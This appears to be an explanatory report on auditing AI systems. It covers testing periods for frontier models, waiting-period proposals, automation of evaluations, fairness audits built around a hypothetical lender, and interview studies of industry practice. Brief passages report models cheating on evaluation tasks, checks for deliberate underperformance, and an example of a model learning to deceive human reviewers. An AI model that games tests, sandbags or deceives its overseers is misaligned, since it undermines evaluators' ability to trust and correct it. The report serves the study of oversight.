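| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
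| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

The testing periods became much shorter after GPT-4o, but they have not shrunk steadily since. METR had more time with GPT-5 than with o1-preview. It also had at least two weeks with o3, so the "less than a week" in the Financial Times report did not apply to every tester. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave outsiders about as little time as OpenAI did. The list is incomplete because many developers do not disclose how long outsiders had. It may also contain errors, since miclchen compiled it with the help of an AI model and only spot-checked it.

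Short schedules also affect which tests evaluators attempt. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, received a first version of Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before the launch. It decided not to give a formal assessment because the experiments it needed would have taken too long to develop.

In autumn 2026, developers began to offer outsiders a different kind of access. Anthropic and OpenAI are both expanding their work with outside evaluators, though *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports doubts about the science and the evaluators' independence. In November, OpenAI announced that staff from four outside organisations would become "embedded assessors". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outsiders "employee level" access, but researchers told NPR that the programme fell far short of that (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program;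 researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

An evaluator who already works inside a company can prepare tests before a model is finished, which leaves more of the time before launch for running them. Readers may still be unable to check the results. METR had unusually deep access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

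### Why longer tasks take longer to test

Many AI products now work as agents on tasks that would take a person hours or days. METR tracks this with a measure called the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model completes half the time. In November 2026, METR added tasks that would take people far longer than those in its original set, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in the update itself, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), that models' abilities were also becoming harder to measure.

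To measure how long a task takes people, an evaluator must pay people to do it. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that the tasks behind METR's original measure mostly took eight hours or less. Having two people complete each of 50 eight-hour tasks takes 800 hours. The same work with 32-hour tasks takes 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars, according to the essay *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*. Ten specialists working full time would need eight weeks to finish the 32-hour tasks.

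Evaluators can build tasks before a model arrives, but the tasks may soon become too easy. Newsroom America reports that METR's original measurements showed time horizons doubling every four months. At that rate, they roughly triple in the six months an evaluator might spend building a new set of tasks. METR's capacity is limited, and its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements may appear some time after a model's release or not at all.

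Long tasks also reduce the number of trials that reviewers can check. If reading the record of one task takes two hours, the reviewers with 960 hours between them can check 480 tasks instead of 28,800 conversations. If none of them fails, the upper limit on the failure rate is 1 in 160. Computing time is often a smaller obstacle, because a company can run hundreds of copies of an agent at once. But if a bug in the test environment spoils a three-day run, the team loses three days, which was all the time the UK institute had with Claude Opus 4.6.

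### When the model changes during testing

Developers often keep training a model while evaluators test a checkpoint, a version saved partway through training. According to The Decoder, a former technical employee of OpenAI called it bad practice to test checkpoints instead of the final model, while OpenAI said its checkpoints were nearly identical to the models it released.

Even nearly identical models can differ in ways that matter to an audit. Suppose the lender's engineers retrain its model in week three, and the new version makes the same decision as the old one on 98% of the 40,000 past applications. The two versions disagree on the other 800. If 200 of those came from members of group B whom only the old version would have approved, the group's approval rate has fallen by 10 percentage points since the team tested it.

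The lender can check this quickly by running both versions on the same file and comparing approval rates. A chatbot is harder to recheck because its answers are open-ended. If half of the 28,800 conversations the two reviewers read come from an early version, only the other 14,400 directly test what users will receive. The upper limit on the final version's failure rate is then 1 in 4,800, or about 200 failures a day. The earlier conversations can lower that limit only if the team has good reason to think the change did not affect the failure rate.

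### Minimum-time rules and proposals

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is the best-known attempt to set an expected testing time. Its safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), covers models that could cause large-scale harm, such as by helping someone build a biological weapon, so it would not apply to the lender's model. Companies that sign the code agree to give their evaluation teams enough time to design, debug, run and analyse tests. The chapter gives the example that "at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks". Signatories must also give outside evaluators adequate time, and access, information and other resources.

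The right period depends on the risk and the method, so 20 days is not a fixed minimum. A company may also skip outside evaluation in two cases. The first is when it searches early but cannot find qualified evaluators, although it must then allow for the extra uncertainty. The second is when the model is similar to one that has already passed and is at least as safe. In the second case, the new model must score no higher than the old one on quick capability tests, apart from minor increases that do not materially raise the risk. The company must also foresee no materially different way for the model to cause harm and know of no other difference that would materially increase the risk.

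CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. Nearly all the testing periods in the table of models are shorter than 20 business days. This doesn't prove that anyone broke the code, because some of the periods predate it and a company's own staff may have tested for longer. The 20 days also don't include time for repairs. Adding ten more for repair and retesting, as in the lender's plan, would bring the total to six weeks.

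The code's testing requirements focus on the period before a company puts a model on the market. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that testing then can be too late, because a company's own staff may misuse a powerful model, the model may act against their intentions, or someone may steal it. Auditors should set the deadline for checking such a model by counting back from its first internal use, which may come months before the public launch.

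In November 2026, LessWrong contributor annawang proposed a legal waiting period in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*. A developer would file a checkpoint's hash, a short fingerprint of its exact weights, with an auditor. For a set number of days, starting at 10 and perhaps rising to 90, the developer could use that checkpoint only for safety testing. The hash would let the auditor confirm that the model in use had not changed since filing. The rule would apply only to model families substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. The auditor could allow early use of one checkpoint to respond to a specific emergency.

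Developers could continue training a checkpoint during the wait. annawang argues that if the rule also blocked training, developers would have a reason to submit fewer checkpoints for testing. Ten calendar days include at most eight working days, so the opening figure is less than half of the example in the EU code.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a longer wait. His principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) include testing and auditing requirements and speed limits on AI that improves itself. Under his plan, a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model in its own AI research, according to *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026). Anthropic has committed to a 14-day version. The wait is mainly meant to slow the cycle in which AI models help build better ones,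 so it would serve a purpose even without testing.

### The argument for a guaranteed testing period

The case for a guaranteed testing period assumes that some serious faults take time to find. Testers found some of GPT-4's capabilities only after two months, which supports this assumption, as does Apollo Research's decision on Claude Opus 4.6. A larger team might have done the work faster in either case, but some work has to happen in sequence because an evaluator often needs to see how a model behaves before designing the next experiment.

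The argument also assumes that developers will not allow enough time unless someone makes them, because a company that waits may lose customers to one that doesn't. The testing periods since 2024 are consistent with this, with some exceptions. Anthropic began using its Mythos model internally on 24 February 2026 and had not released it to the public four months later, according to AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment*. Yet in the same month that it began using Mythos, it gave the UK institute only three working days with Claude Opus 4.6. Voluntary restraint evidently varies between models even within one company, so outsiders cannot rely on it when planning.

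If a rule bound every competitor, a company would lose much less by waiting. This premise is fairly strong within one country but weaker across borders. In 2025, for example, OpenAI competed with the Chinese company DeepSeek, which an American rule might not reach.

Finally, the extra testing must do more good than the delay does harm. Delaying even an ordinary product can do harm. If the lender's new model would approve 50 more good borrowers a week than the old one, a four-week delay would deny 200 people a loan they would have repaid. But the lender can't know the new model is better until it has tested it, so this objection to delay is weakest when the audit has barely begun.

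For the most advanced models, AI Futures Notes raises a more serious objection. If a rule delays only public release, the developer can keep using the model privately to build a stronger one. The public then sees less of what AI can do, and the company's advantage over everyone else grows. The author is "far from confident" that such delays do net harm, and accepts that they probably reduce the short-term risk of misuse. The objection applies to rules that start at public release, and is partly an argument for extending them to internal use.

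In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, Patel (2026) proposes requiring a model to be public for at least 90 days before it helps build its successor. Millions of users would reveal faults that no test team could find, but they would also be exposed to those faults, so developers would still need time to test the model before the 90 days began.

A waiting period causes less delay if the developer can keep working in the meantime. Gould and Bostock used a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group, to estimate how much waiting periods would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In the model, a 60-day wait before each new model's internal use delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37, because research continued with the previous model, which was only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock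 consider these delays too short to achieve Amodei's aims. But if the forecast is roughly right, it suggests that developers could make time for testing with only a modest overall delay.

Critics can also object that a company could file its hash, do nothing for ten days and still comply with a rule that sets a fixed period. A rule can reduce this problem by specifying work as well as time, as the EU code does by asking for qualified staff, computing power and access to versions of the model with the fewest safeguards. If a rule requires only completed work, a company in a hurry can choose tests that finish quickly. A minimum period combined with a list of required tests guards against both problems.

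### What automation shortens

OpenAI's reply to the Financial Times suggests that automation can make up for a short schedule, and for some parts of an audit it can. Programs can run thousands of tests overnight, and AI models can read the results. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), when METR tested GPT-5, an AI review of the model's written reasoning found many cases of cheating on tasks. The review helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. But METR also relied on OpenAI's answers to questions about how the company had trained and tested the model, and an automated review of the transcripts could not have supplied those answers.

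For the chatbot, an AI filter could read far more conversations than the two reviewers and pass them the suspicious ones. Suppose it reads 2.88 million conversations and flags 1% of them, and the reviewers find no real failures among the 28,800 it flags. If the filter catches 90% of failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 1 in 860,000, or just over one failure a day instead of 100. If it catches only 10%, the limit is about ten a day.

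The team must therefore measure how many failures the filter misses. It could plant 30 known failures, and if the filter caught them all, the rule of three would suggest the filter misses no more than about 10% of failures of that kind. The filter might still miss a kind that nobody thought to plant. The team would also need 2.88 million realistic conversations, which a company without users would have to simulate.

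AI models are less helpful in deciding what to test. METR asked models to design evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This result dates from November 2026 and may not last, but for now a team should set aside human time for designing tests and judging ambiguous results.

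The table applies these points to the lender's plan, with invented but plausible savings.

| Part of the audit | Days without automation | Days with automation | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | 5 | 5 | Lawyers and privacy staff weigh the risks |
| Labelling | 8 | 7 | Applicants reply when they choose |
| Running tests | 3 | 1 | Some tests fail and need another run |
| Analysis | 4 | 3 | People decide which gaps matter and what caused them |
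| Repair | 6 | 4 | Lending and legal staff must agree to the change |
| Retesting | 4 | 2 | People check the decisions that changed |

Automation cuts the plan from 30 days to 22. Repair and retesting now take six days, which moves the last useful date from day 20 to day 24. The findings arrive on day 16, so the lender could absorb a one-week delay in legal review but not a two-week one. Permission and labelling take 12 of the 22 days, and faster software would barely shorten either. The lender can save more time by asking for permission and sending out its survey before the new model is ready to test.

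## When ethics goals conflict with product goals

An audit can stall because the people it depends on have other priorities. In the hypothetical lender's six-week plan, engineers must spend ten days repairing and retesting the new model. The company pays them to ship it on time, and auditors usually can't make them do anything else.

### Three constraints on fairness work

For *Pragmatic Fairness* (2025), Smith, Madaio and colleagues interviewed 21 experts, 10 from universities and 11 from industry, about how companies check machine-learning products for unfairness. Their main example was recommender systems, which choose the songs, posts or products each user sees. The experts described three constraints: competing interests, a lack of power or access, and the need for support from senior managers. Smith, who conducted the interviews, found the experts through personal contacts and asked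 them to suggest others. Smith's dissertation on recommendation systems gives a longer account.

Ethics goals compete with product goals because the people who check a model usually don't own it. One interviewee said that product teams sometimes express interest in a fairness check but have no time that quarter, so they ask the auditor to come back in three to six months. The interviewee thought this was reasonable, but the lender would have launched its model long before then. The interests of a product's users can also conflict. A music service that recommends more new artists helps those artists, but may play listeners songs they like less.

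Interviewees often lacked the power to decide what to measure, because managers or national laws had already settled what counted as fair. Many also lacked access to users or their demographic data. One said that asking the public about unreleased features was too great a publicity risk, even if people signed confidentiality agreements. Another said that nobody could test a model on 4,000 people from every country in the two weeks before it shipped.

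Fairness work had to increase revenue, or at least not reduce it, to win support. One interviewee described colleagues who believed in the work but knew that other tasks would get them promoted. Evaluators also chose measures that executives could understand quickly. One evaluator conceded that simpler measures might give a worse evaluation, but saw them as a start the team could improve on later.

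### Pragmatic fairness

The social scientist Herbert Simon used "satisficing" to mean accepting an option that is good enough under the constraints instead of seeking the best one. Smith defines pragmatic fairness as the process by which business constraints lead to satisficing. The table lists choices that interviewees described and what each could miss.

| Constraint | What teams did | What they could miss |
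|---|---|---|
| Competing interests | Started with known harms | Harms that nobody has reported |
| Competing interests | Reduced unfairness only while a business measure stayed within a limit | Unfairness that is expensive to fix |
| Lack of power or access | Had staff imagine and test for harms | Experiences unfamiliar to the staff |
| Lack of power or access | Tested only some of the 12 to 15 identity characteristics on their list | Harm to the groups they left out |
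| Lack of power or access | Measured inequality across all users | Which groups do worse |
| Need for buy-in | Chose simple measures | Problems that need a more complex measure |
| Need for buy-in | Waited for complaints | Harm to people who don't complain |
| Need for buy-in | Compared groups that matter to the business, such as large and small music producers | Gaps by race or gender |

Some of these choices are more useful than they may look. Comparing large and small music producers may reveal social inequality, since poorer musicians are less likely to have a big company behind them. One team kept test accounts for imaginary users, such as a nurse in Bangladesh, and looked at what the model recommended to them. The interviewee who described this knew it could not replace recruiting real nurses, but thought it gave the team some sense of another person's experience.

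Reacting to complaints is riskier. Teams learned of problems from social media and customer service, which helped them persuade managers to act, but by then someone had been harmed. Complaints can also point to the wrong problem. In the earlier illustration, the lender rejected 300 good applicants in group B and 2,300 outside it. If 2% of each group complained, the lender would receive 6 complaints from group B and 46 from everyone else. A manager who counted complaints would conclude that group B had little to complain about, although the lender had rejected 25% of group B's good applicants and only 10% of the others.

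Simple measures can also understate a problem. The lender's 10.5-point gap in approval rates is easy to explain to an executive. Its gap in true positive rates takes longer to explain, but was 15 points in the same illustration.

### Limits on lost profit and limits on unfairness

Three interviewees from industry described a common way to settle conflicts between fairness and business goals. They made the product as fair as they could while keeping a business measure, such as how much people used a social media feed, within a set limit. They set no minimum standard of fairness. Smith suggests that in an ideal world companies might do the reverse, pursuing business goals only as far as a limit on unfairness allowed.

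Suppose the lender's engineers build three candidate models. For each model, the table shows the gap in approval rates between group B and everyone else, and the expected profit as a percentage of the most profitable model's.

| Candidate | Approval gap | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 8 points | 100 |
| Model 2 | 5 points | 99.4 |
| Model 3 | 2 points | 97 |

If the lender will give up at most 1% of profit, it can use Model 1 or Model 2, and it picks Model 2 because the gap is smaller. If it will accept a gap of at most 3 points, only Model 3 qualifies. Moving from Model 1 to Model 2 costs 0.2% of profit for each point the gap shrinks, and moving from Model 2 to Model 3 costs 0.8% per point. Companies that limit lost profit therefore tend to fix only the cheap part of a problem.

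The two kinds of limit differ most when the results are bad. Suppose all three gaps turn out to be 3 points wider in the new region, at 11, 8 and 5 points. Under the limit on lost profit, the lender would still choose Model 2, now with a gap of 8 points. At least one model will always pass this limit, because the most profitable model loses no profit. The limit on the gap rules out all three models, so the lender must repair one, delay the launch or openly relax its standard. But a limit on the gap alone could force the lender to choose a model that loses money.

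The lender can use both limits. With a maximum gap of 5 points and a maximum loss of 1%, it would choose Model 2. With a maximum gap of 3 points and the same maximum loss, no candidate would qualify, and the launch reviewers would have to decide which limit mattered more. Managers may dislike making that decision, but with a limit on profit loss alone, the lender would have put profit ahead of the gap without anyone noticing.

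The result also depends on what the lender measures a loss against. Suppose its current model earns 96 on the same scale. All three candidates would then increase profit, and the lender would choose Model 3 under a limit of 1% below the current model's profit. A team that wants more room for fairness should ask whether managers are comparing the candidates with the current product or with the most profitable one the engineers could build.

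Even with reliable group labels, the margin of error on each gap is about 2 points, so Model 3's true gap could be above the 3-point limit. The profit figures may be even less certain, because Models 2 and 3 probably narrow the gap by approving people in group B whom the lender used to reject, and the lender has no repayment records for them. A loss of 0.6% is therefore partly a guess about whether they would repay, and a more pessimistic guess could rule out Model 2.

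People can also keep using a limit out of habit, without questioning it. US employment regulators have long used the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb under which a group's selection rate is a warning sign if it is less than 80% of the highest group's. Watkins and Chen (2024), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, criticise software toolkits that build in this rule as a test of fairness, because this erases important legal distinctions. The lender's past approval rate for group B was about 83% of the rate for everyone else, so such a toolkit would have passed the lender's past approvals as fair.

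Two of the experts Smith interviewed suggested that panels of randomly selected citizens, advised by specialists, could make difficult choices such as which fairness measure to use. Smith thinks this could help but warns that companies tend to offer such panels few options. For example, a panel might choose between limits of 3 and 5 points without being able to ask whether the lender should use the model at all.

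### Who can change a launch

Other interview studies suggest that auditors' lack of authority matters more than open hostility to their work. *Fairness-in-the-Workflow* (Yan, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews from 2022 with 11 people who built recommender systems at seven large technology companies. All 11 spent at most 10% of their time on fairness. For an engineer at the lender, that would be at most three of the 30 working days before launch, but the repair alone takes six. Most interviewees were neutral about having more time for fairness, and one said that work on "important" metrics had more impact.

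Every company in the study had a fairness team, but it usually joined a project only after testing with real users had begun. Most interviewees could choose whether to follow its advice. They normally removed a single feature from the model if the team asked, but a request that took a lot of work needed "another broader discussion". Lawyers, by contrast, joined at the start and gave clear reasons, and the engineers treated their refusals as final. The engineers wanted equally clear guidance from the fairness team, so the difference may come partly from how the two teams communicate, not only from how much power they have.

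*Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) reports on interviews conducted in 2023 with 26 people who worked on AI ethics at eight US technology companies. One interviewee, whose company had well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures, was called in before a major launch and told that there were three months left and that "it doesn't matter what you find or what you think". Interviewees said they had much more control over measuring problems than over fixing them, because measuring doesn't force a product team to give anything up.

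When product teams did make changes, they often preferred quick ones. One company blocked a list of words before public demonstrations of its new products, and the list broke other systems at the company. Staff had already found some of the problems that made the news after products launched, but had not been given time to fix them.

The ethics staff had the most influence when they could point to a legal risk. They could also appeal to product quality, or act during a public crisis, when managers gave them unusual freedom. One product manager said there was "just virtually no way" to get fairness work approved if it clearly hurt the product and addressed no legal risk in the short or medium term. If this holds for lenders, the April 2026 changes to US credit rules have weakened the best argument the hypothetical lender's auditors have. Their product-quality argument is weak too, because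 group B is small. Approving all 300 good group B applicants whom the lender wrongly rejected would increase its number of good loans by only 1.4%.

Boufaied, Nguyen and de Souza Santos (2025), in *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, interviewed 26 practitioners with ties to 23 countries and found that their priorities varied. They report that most left fairness out when it competed with performance, usability and deadlines, though they cite only ten people for this. One called fairness "a cherry on top of the cake". A few put fairness first and said they would extend a deadline for it, and another would deliver on time but tell the customer which problems remained. Some confused fairness with overall accuracy, and one said a model for COVID-19 data was fair if its accuracy was above 80%.

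Staff without authority over product decisions often rely on their colleagues' cooperation. In *Investigating Practices and Opportunities for Cross-functional Collaboration around AI Fairness*, Deng, Yildirim and colleagues (2023) studied 23 practitioners at 17 companies through interviews and workshops. Many did what the researchers call bridging, such as explaining fairness to colleagues in other roles and agreeing with them on how to measure it. One engineer wrote teaching materials in their spare time. Companies seldom recognised this work, so it could stop when a volunteer became busy or left.

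Practitioners also attached fairness work to something the company already requires, such as a privacy review, a tactic the researchers call piggybacking. The lender could add questions about group B to the legal and privacy review at the start of its six-week plan. That would save a meeting and give the questions a fixed place in the schedule. But a privacy reviewer mainly checks whether the company needs the data and will protect it, and could approve a model that treats applicants unfairly. Some of the practitioners feared that such tactics would compromise their aims in the long run.

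The five studies together cover at most 107 people, since some may have taken part in more than one. The researchers recruited mostly through personal contacts, social media and referrals, and the people who agreed to talk may not be typical. Deng and colleagues received 42 responses for their second round of workshops but gained six new participants. They suspect that the sensitive subject put people off.

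This selection could bias the results in either direction. If these volunteers care more about fairness than their colleagues do, ordinary product teams may do even less about it. But frustrated staff may also be keener to talk, which would make conflict look more common than it is. The studies therefore provide little evidence of how many companies ignore their auditors, but better evidence of how this happens, especially where engineers and ethics staff, interviewed by different researchers, both describe advice that product teams are free to ignore.

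### The case for a good-enough audit

The argument for pragmatic fairness has three premises: no fairness evaluation can be complete, a team that insists on a complete one will end up with none, and a partial evaluation is better than none. If all three are true, a team should do the best evaluation it can within its constraints.

A complete evaluation is almost certainly impossible, because a product can be unfair to more combinations of people than anyone can test. Fazelpour and Lipton, in *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, add that ideals such as justice cannot be expressed naturally in a framework that deals only with predictions. Smith draws on the economist Amartya Sen, who argued that people can reduce injustice without first agreeing on what a perfectly just world looks like. The lender doesn't need a full theory of fair credit to see that rejecting good applicants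 more often in group B is a problem.

But this premise is easy to apply too broadly. An audit may be incomplete because nobody could do more, or because the company chose not to pay for more. The lender cannot learn before launch whether a new three-year loan will be repaid, but it can survey past applicants about their race, which takes eight working days in its plan. If it skips the survey and calls the result pragmatic, it is treating its own choice as an unavoidable limit. For each missing piece of evidence, auditors should therefore report how much time and money it would have taken to get and who decided against getting it.

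The second premise, that insisting on a complete evaluation results in no evaluation, is fairly accurate for many employees. An auditor whose advice is optional will probably be ignored if they demand six months of research. But critics of partial audits rarely demand completeness. They can ask for a minimum standard and for the launch to wait until the product meets it. The lender already has a working model and could keep using it for another month. It could also decide not to replace the model, or not to enter the new region.

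Companies do sometimes put other concerns ahead of product goals. The engineers whom Yan and colleagues interviewed obeyed their lawyers, a few practitioners in Boufaied and colleagues' study extended deadlines, and in 2025 OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update days after releasing it. These examples show that a company can stop for a reason it takes seriously, but not that it would stop for an auditor who can't point to a legal problem or a public crisis. The premise is therefore much stronger as advice to a junior auditor than as an excuse for the executives who set the deadline.

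Delaying the launch can also harm the people an audit is meant to protect if the old model is less fair to group B than the new one. A partial audit may be the quickest way to find out which model is fairer to them.

The premise most open to dispute is that a partial evaluation is better than none. A partial check can find a real fault, but passing one can give managers false comfort and do harm if they drop other safeguards as a result. Suppose that 20 out of 100 new products are seriously unfair. With no audit, worried managers have staff review a sample of each product's decisions by hand, which catches half of the unfair products and leaves 10. Suppose instead that a quick audit catches 6 of the 20. If managers keep the manual review, it catches half of the remaining 14, and only 7 unfair products reach the public. If they drop the review for every product that passes the audit, all 14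 reach the public, 4 more than with no audit.

Ahlawat and colleagues describe research on a related field, corporate privacy, where teams' policies and review procedures satisfied regulators and courts but often did little to protect consumers. They worry that companies could likewise do only the AI ethics work that suits regulators or improves the product. Smith admits that simplified measures, imaginary users and waiting for complaints can make harm worse, and that working only within business limits may reinforce existing power structures.

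One reply from defenders of pragmatic fairness is that small efforts can grow. In the study by Ahlawat and colleagues, some release reviews were optional at first and became compulsory once senior managers supported them, and an emergency fix for sensitive posts led to a broader project. But interviewees chose which cases to mention, and nobody counted the small efforts that failed to grow. Interviewees also described teams that lost their staff in layoffs, so a company that accepts a weak first audit on the promise of a better one should set a date and a budget for the second.

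Another reply is that pursuing an ideal directly can backfire. One person in Smith's research thought a dating app would be fairer if it showed people a wider range of profiles, but pointed out that this assumed everyone would be kind. Some users might receive hateful messages from people who did not want to see them. Sahlgren's *When the Ideal Does Not Compute* describes a wider debate over whether fairness methods designed for ideal conditions are useful amid real injustice. The dating app example is a reason to test a remedy before adopting it, but doesn't justify lowering the standard of testing.

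Teams can also reduce the risk of false reassurance with little effort. One of Smith's interviewees recommended writing down in plain English what a rise or fall in a measure would mean for an affected person, then asking how the measure could improve without helping anyone. For example, the lender could narrow its gap from 8 points to 2 by rejecting another 2,280 people outside group B, which would leave nobody in group B better off. If the team works this out before testing, it can require that approvals in group B rise as well as that the gap narrow.

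These replies justify a partial audit when the only alternative is no audit and managers don't treat a pass as a reason to drop other checks. They justify it less well when the company controls its own launch date. Satisficing requires a standard for what is good enough, and the common limit on lost profit sets that standard only for the business. If the lender also decides in advance how large a gap is too large, and is willing to keep its old model when every candidate exceeds that limit, it can use an imperfect audit without having to accept whatever gap the audit finds.

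## Choosing what to audit first

Most teams can think of more audits than they have time to do. Besides comparing groups, the hypothetical lender could check whether its new model works in the new region, whether its refusal letters give the right reasons and whether fraudsters can fool the model. Triage means deciding which of these audits to do first. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) note in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that, under the US government's risk management framework for AI, organisations are expected to do this because resources are limited and some risks are worse than others.

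### A short questionnaire for many systems

A company with many models can use a short questionnaire to cover all of them and then study some in depth. Ashar, Ginena and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments at Scale*, analysed 107 such questionnaires and eight interviews at a large audio-streaming platform. They do not name the company, but several of them have worked at Spotify, and Spotify's *Lessons Learned from Algorithmic Impact Assessments in Practice* describes a very similar programme. Spotify compares the assessments to maps that highlight "hotspots".

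Each product team answered more than two dozen questions with help from a trained colleague. The questions covered whether the team had measured unequal outcomes, what a realistic worst case would be and what prevented the team from running tests. The colleagues then turned the answers into plans for short-term and long-term work. The company used the answers to decide which systems needed a deeper technical assessment or an outside review, and did not treat a completed questionnaire as a full audit.

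The questionnaires showed that one system made compilations of an artist's songs but left out artists with too few tracks. They also showed that recommendations could be less relevant in countries where the company had little data about listeners. Ashar and colleagues report that the process improved search and recommendations, but they do not say how many systems went on to a deeper audit or how many faults the questionnaires missed.

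Teams named three kinds of obstacle. Many did not know how to measure fairness or how large a gap should worry them. Some had inherited old systems they barely understood, or relied on systems whose owners had other priorities. Teams also lacked time and engineers, and they struggled to prioritize problems they had identified themselves over other commitments until the company made fixing such problems a general priority. They asked for a scorecard to rank the work and clearer rules about who should decide.

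A questionnaire can only reveal what a team knows or suspects. Suppose that 20 of 107 systems have a serious fault, and the questionnaire flags 15 of them along with 20 sound systems. The company then needs 35 deep audits instead of 107, but five faulty systems remain among the 72 that were not flagged. If the company also audits 10 of those 72 at random, it has about a 54% chance of picking at least one of the five. Adding a few random audits therefore takes little extra work and helps the company check whether the questionnaire works.

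### How teams choose groups and measures

Once a team has chosen a system, it must decide which groups to compare and what to measure. *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems* (Madaio, Egede and colleagues, 2022) studied 33 practitioners from ten teams at three technology companies. Seven teams took part in workshops to plan a disaggregated evaluation. Every team listed more groups than one evaluation could cover, and team members rarely agreed on which should come first. The table shows the reasons they gave.

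| Reason for choosing a group | Example from the workshops | Who may have to wait |
|---|---|---|
| The harm seems severe | Multiplying the harm by the share of users affected | Small groups, and people whose experiences the team doesn't know |
| The data or the repair is easy | Improving text prediction for speakers of British English | Groups with little data |
| The fault could cause bad publicity | Asking what might go viral | People who cannot publicise a complaint |
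| The group matters to the business | Starting with the languages of the most valuable markets | Speakers of less profitable languages |

Each of these reasons can deepen existing inequities. Speakers of British English are unlikely to get especially poor text predictions and are not usually considered marginalised. One manager pointed out that if the product makes people more productive, speakers of languages that get it two years late will fall further behind. Teams without demographic data considered collecting it from their own colleagues, who were unlikely to resemble the people the product served worst.

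Business priorities affected the choice of measure too. Government auditors wanted one team's fraud detector to be strict, while money-transfer companies did not want to lose customers. The team "gave in to the commercial point of view". Nobody had consulted the people whose payments the detector might wrongly block, so those people had no say in the choice of measure.

Managers of several teams also wanted evidence of unfairness before they would pay for an evaluation, but the teams needed the evaluation to get that evidence. A small pilot can sometimes provide enough evidence to persuade managers, which is a good reason to do a cheap audit early even if its subject is not the most serious one.

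The workshops show how people reason when researchers ask them to plan, which may differ from what they do at work. The teams had two to six weeks between sessions, and none discussed the plan in that time. Six of the seven teams worked on language products, so the findings may apply less well to a lender.

### Newer evidence

Companies now seem to plan more of this work in advance. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of practitioners. In the early studies, most fairness testing was improvised, often after a public incident. Studies published after 2023 more often describe established procedures. Nearly all of this evidence comes from what practitioners told researchers, and only two of the 161 papers report controlled experiments.

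A team with an audit procedure still has to choose what to examine first. For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 developers of AI agents at IBM and asked each to rank five risks to their product. The developers' reasons for their rankings mostly concerned the product's success. Fourteen mentioned the quality of the agent's work, 13 whether people would use it, 12 failures after release, 11 legal compliance and 9 business goals. They paid less attention to wider effects such as job losses.

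Some of the IBM developers gave a risk higher priority because they did not know how to fix it, whereas the earlier workshop teams had favoured easy repairs. But 14 developers considered how confident they were in their system, and tended to rank a risk lower if they trusted the parts involved. One worried less about a certain error because the team's agents "don't hallucinate anymore". If they still do, the team's confidence keeps the error off the list of things to test. Lee and colleagues studied a single company and asked about risks to reduce, not audits to run, so their results are only indirect evidence about triage.

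### Five rules and where they fail

Teams often audit for known harms first because they know those harms are real, but a list of known harms can miss faults in a new model. All the lender's complaints come from the old region and concern the old model. If the new model wrongly treats a recent house move as a sign of risk, nobody has suffered from that yet, so the fault will not be on the list.

Starting with legal duties protects the company and usually wins managers' support, but it also means that the law determines which harms count. In four surveys covered by Deng and colleagues, practitioners ranked privacy above every other concern, which fits the strong influence of privacy law. Since the April 2026 changes to US credit rules, a US lender that starts with its legal duties might stop looking for unintended gaps between groups, even though a wrongful rejection harms an applicant as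 much as before.

A team that starts with the largest group of users can help the most people, but it may never get to the small groups. Suppose one fault wrongly rejects 2% of the 38,000 applicants outside group B, and another wrongly rejects 15% of the 2,000 inside it. The first affects 760 people and the second 300, so the team would start with the first, even though the second affects a much larger share of its group. The new region would come last because it has no customers yet.

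A team that chooses the audit with the easiest data will finish it, but may miss the most likely problem. For example, a lender that knows every applicant's age but not their race would compare age groups. If it then used its remaining time on other comparisons by age, it could produce a long report without checking for the racial gap it had most reason to suspect.

Starting with the worst harm is a poor choice when the audit has little chance of finding it, even though it seems the most responsible one. The team then spends its time on a test that will probably find nothing and leaves other faults in place.

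### Failure mode and effects analysis

Engineers in aviation, medicine and other fields rank dangers using failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). They list the ways each part of a system could fail, then record the causes and effects of each failure and what might prevent it. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) gives the example of an AI model that learns to deceive because its training rewarded answers that tricked human reviewers. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) presents a version of the method for AI that also covers failures in an agent's planning and in communication between agents. This version links each failure to signs staff could watch for and controls that could limit the damage.

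In a common form of the method, a team scores each failure from 1 to 10 on severity, likelihood and how hard it is to detect, then multiplies the three scores. The table shows invented scores for three dangers facing the lender.

| Danger | Severity | Likelihood | Difficulty of detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model rejects good applicants in group B too often | 8 | 4 | 2 | 64 |
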